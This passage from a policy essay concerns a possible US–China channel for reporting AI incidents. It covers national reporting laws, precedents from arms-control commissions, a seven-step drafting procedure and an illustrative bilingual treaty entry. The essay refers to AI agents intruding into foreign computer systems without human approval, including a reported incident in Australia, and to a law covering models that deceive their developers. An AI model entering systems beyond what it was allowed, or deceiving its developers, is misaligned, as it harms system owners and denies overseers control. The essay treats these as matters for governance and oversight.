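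None of the triggers covers the merchant ship incident, although it came closest to an armed confrontation. A near miss may be worth reporting because the next ship could be Chinese. But no military will readily tell a rival how its intelligence went wrong, so military near misses probably belong in a defence channel, with their own trigger.

Triolo said that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He is right about the order, because a government can't report incidents it doesn't know about. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the Australian intrusion, about three months after it happened.

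American and Chinese reporting rules are uneven and weren't written to match. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts under that law only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers. The reports go to a California state office, and Congress doesn't seem to have created an equivalent national duty. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and a May 2026 policy directs developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. A joint threshold can't usefully be lower than the domestic reporting threshold in either country, because that country's government wouldn't learn of the smaller cases.

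Domestic reporting also requires someone to read the reports. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. He thinks its survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first alert could therefore contain only a few details, such as the time, the affected system and whether the operator has stopped the agent.

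### How treaty commissions settled disputed words

American and Soviet officials expected questions to arise after they signed the ABM Treaty, so they created the Standing Consultative Commission to resolve them. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and its proceedings stayed confidential unless both sides agreed to publish them. In the 1970s American officials complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests, which might have counted as testing "in an ABM mode". The activity stopped soon afterwards, and the commission worked out the joint reading of that phrase in 1978, six years after the treaty.

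The commission's privacy helped by letting the Soviet government change its conduct without admitting a violation. But the commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the Soviet government didn't want to stop building it. It did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

A text agreed by a commission may also fail to win approval at home. By the 1990s the two sides needed to distinguish banned missile defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. In 1997 they signed agreed statements that set exact limits. For example, an interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second was permitted if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. President Clinton never submitted the statements to a sceptical Senate, and they never entered into force.

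New START gave its Bilateral Consultative Commission more authority, letting it change the treaty's detailed protocol without a formal amendment as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Either side could also bring it questions about a new kind of weapon. An AI agreement could copy both powers, with a short definition that only ministers can change and an annex of cases that experts can update. The commission had the same weakness as the maritime talks. Russia postponed one of its meetings in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

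The English and Russian versions of both nuclear treaties are equally authentic, so neither prevails. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, readers presume that a term means the same in each language. If a difference remains after ordinary interpretation, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. This rule works poorly when the difference is deliberate. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué on diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, while the Chinese text uses 承认 (chéngrèn), which can also mean "recognises". American officials told the Senate they regarded the English text as binding.

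### A drafting procedure

The two governments could draft one term at a time in the following order.

1. Ministers choose a term and state what it is for, such as deciding when to send an alert. The same word may need another definition for a ban.
2. Each side writes its own definition in its own language, quoting the domestic rules it would have to change. McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap in a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese AI documents, so the drafters wouldn't be starting from nothing.
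3. Engineers, lawyers and translators from both sides separately classify the same set of past and invented cases, then compare their answers.
4. They draft the English and Chinese together, sentence by sentence. Translators who weren't in the room translate each version back.
5. Companies and testing institutes apply the draft to the previous year's incidents and count how many alerts it would have produced. If the answer is none or five thousand, the drafters start again.
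6. Ministers adopt the entry as an agreed statement, with both languages equally authentic, and publish it.
7. A standing group of experts decides new cases and adds them to the annex. It sends anything that would change the definition itself back to ministers.

In this process, experts do most of the work and officials make the decisions, which is one way to narrow Xiao's gap. The third step will probably take the longest, partly because people have collected few good cases. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complains of a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger or escalate a war, and says we should work on them before something terrible happens.

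### A sample entry

The entry below is an illustration. No government has proposed or approved it. The decisions on cases are invented, although the cases resemble real events.

| Part | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Notifiable AI incident | 应通报的人工智能事件 |
| Definition | An AI agent that a person or organisation in one party's territory operates enters or alters a computer system in the other party's territory, without the owner's consent and without a human having specifically approved that act | 由一方境内的个人或者机构运营的人工智能智能体，未经系统所有者同意，且未经人类具体批准该行为，进入或者更改另一方境内的计算机系统 |
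| Included | Events during tests; events that cause no damage; acts that only another AI system approved | 测试期间发生的事件；未造成损害的事件；仅由其他人工智能系统批准的行为 |
| Excluded | Reading public web pages; intrusions that a human specifically ordered; wrong advice to a human | 浏览公开网页；由人类具体下令实施的入侵；向人类提供的错误建议 |
| Decided case 1 | An agent in a hacking test breaks into a company's servers in the other country: included | 智能体在网络攻击测试中侵入另一国公司的服务器：属于 |
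| Decided case 2 | An agent enters a health data portal in a third country: excluded | 智能体进入第三国的卫生数据门户：不属于 |
| Decided case 3 | Software wrongly reports nuclear material on a merchant ship: excluded, and referred to the military channel | 软件误报商船载有核物质：不属于，转交军事渠道处理 |
| Evidence accepted | The owner's access records; the agent's logs; the operator's approval record, if the operator lodged its hash beforehand | 系统所有者的访问记录；智能体的运行日志；运营者的审批记录（须事先提交其哈希值） |
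| Time limit | 24 hours after the operator's government learns of the event | 运营者所在国政府获悉事件后24小时内 |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, then every six months; the entry stays in force until both parties replace it | 2027年6月1日，此后每六个月复审一次；双方以新条目取代之前，本条目继续有效 |

The Chinese term uses 事件 (shìjiàn), the word for "incident" in China's account of the September agreement. Tsinghua CISS's Chinese translation of an article by Xiao uses 事故 (shìgù) for incidents involving frontier AI. 事故 usually implies an accident, so a Chinese official who read that word might not report an intrusion in which the agent did what it was trying to do. The entry also describes the agent getting into a system without human approval, rather than using the words 自主 ("autonomous") or 安全 ("safety" or "security").

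Bessent has spoken of alerts about incidents involving a country's own models, according to EconoTimes. The sample bases alerts on who operates the agent, not whose model it is, because anyone can download many Chinese models. If somebody in Brazil ran one and it broke into an American bank, Beijing would probably know nothing about it. No alert would be due in that case, even though both governments would want to know.

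The exclusion for intrusions that a human ordered gives both governments the espionage exception they would want. But if China found an American AI agent in one of its networks and had received no alert, it could reasonably suspect that somebody had sent the agent on purpose. An intelligence agency could avoid that suspicion by falsely reporting an accident. The evidence row makes that harder, since the agency would need to have lodged the hash of an approval record beforehand, but an agency that planned ahead could do so.

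### Will the list go out of date?

Liu's doubt about fixed lines applies to any entry like this, because in a year agents may do things that nobody thought to include. How quickly an entry goes out of date depends on what it describes. The sample entry describes entering somebody's computer without consent, which will mean much the same whatever kind of model does it. An entry that listed particular training methods, or set a limit in FLOP, would need updating far sooner.

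China has shown that frequent revision is possible. TC260 published versions of its AI safety framework in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to The Straits Times, the second version added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence would come before any loss of control. But TC260 didn't need American consent, and two governments will take longer to agree on a change. They are unlikely to produce a new definition every six months. New decided cases are more realistic, since they apply the existing definition and don't need ministers' involvement.

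The parties also have to decide what happens when they miss a review date. If the old entry lapses, a government that dislikes it can end it by refusing to meet. If the entry stays in force, a government that benefits from outdated wording can block every change. The risk from keeping an old entry is much smaller for alerts, since an outdated entry still produces some useful warnings. The choice is harder for a ban on training runs above a fixed size, because a fixed limit restrains developers less each year. The parties could agree that the limit falls by a set amount every year unless both decide otherwise, so that a government that wanted to keep the old limit would have to attend the review and argue for it.
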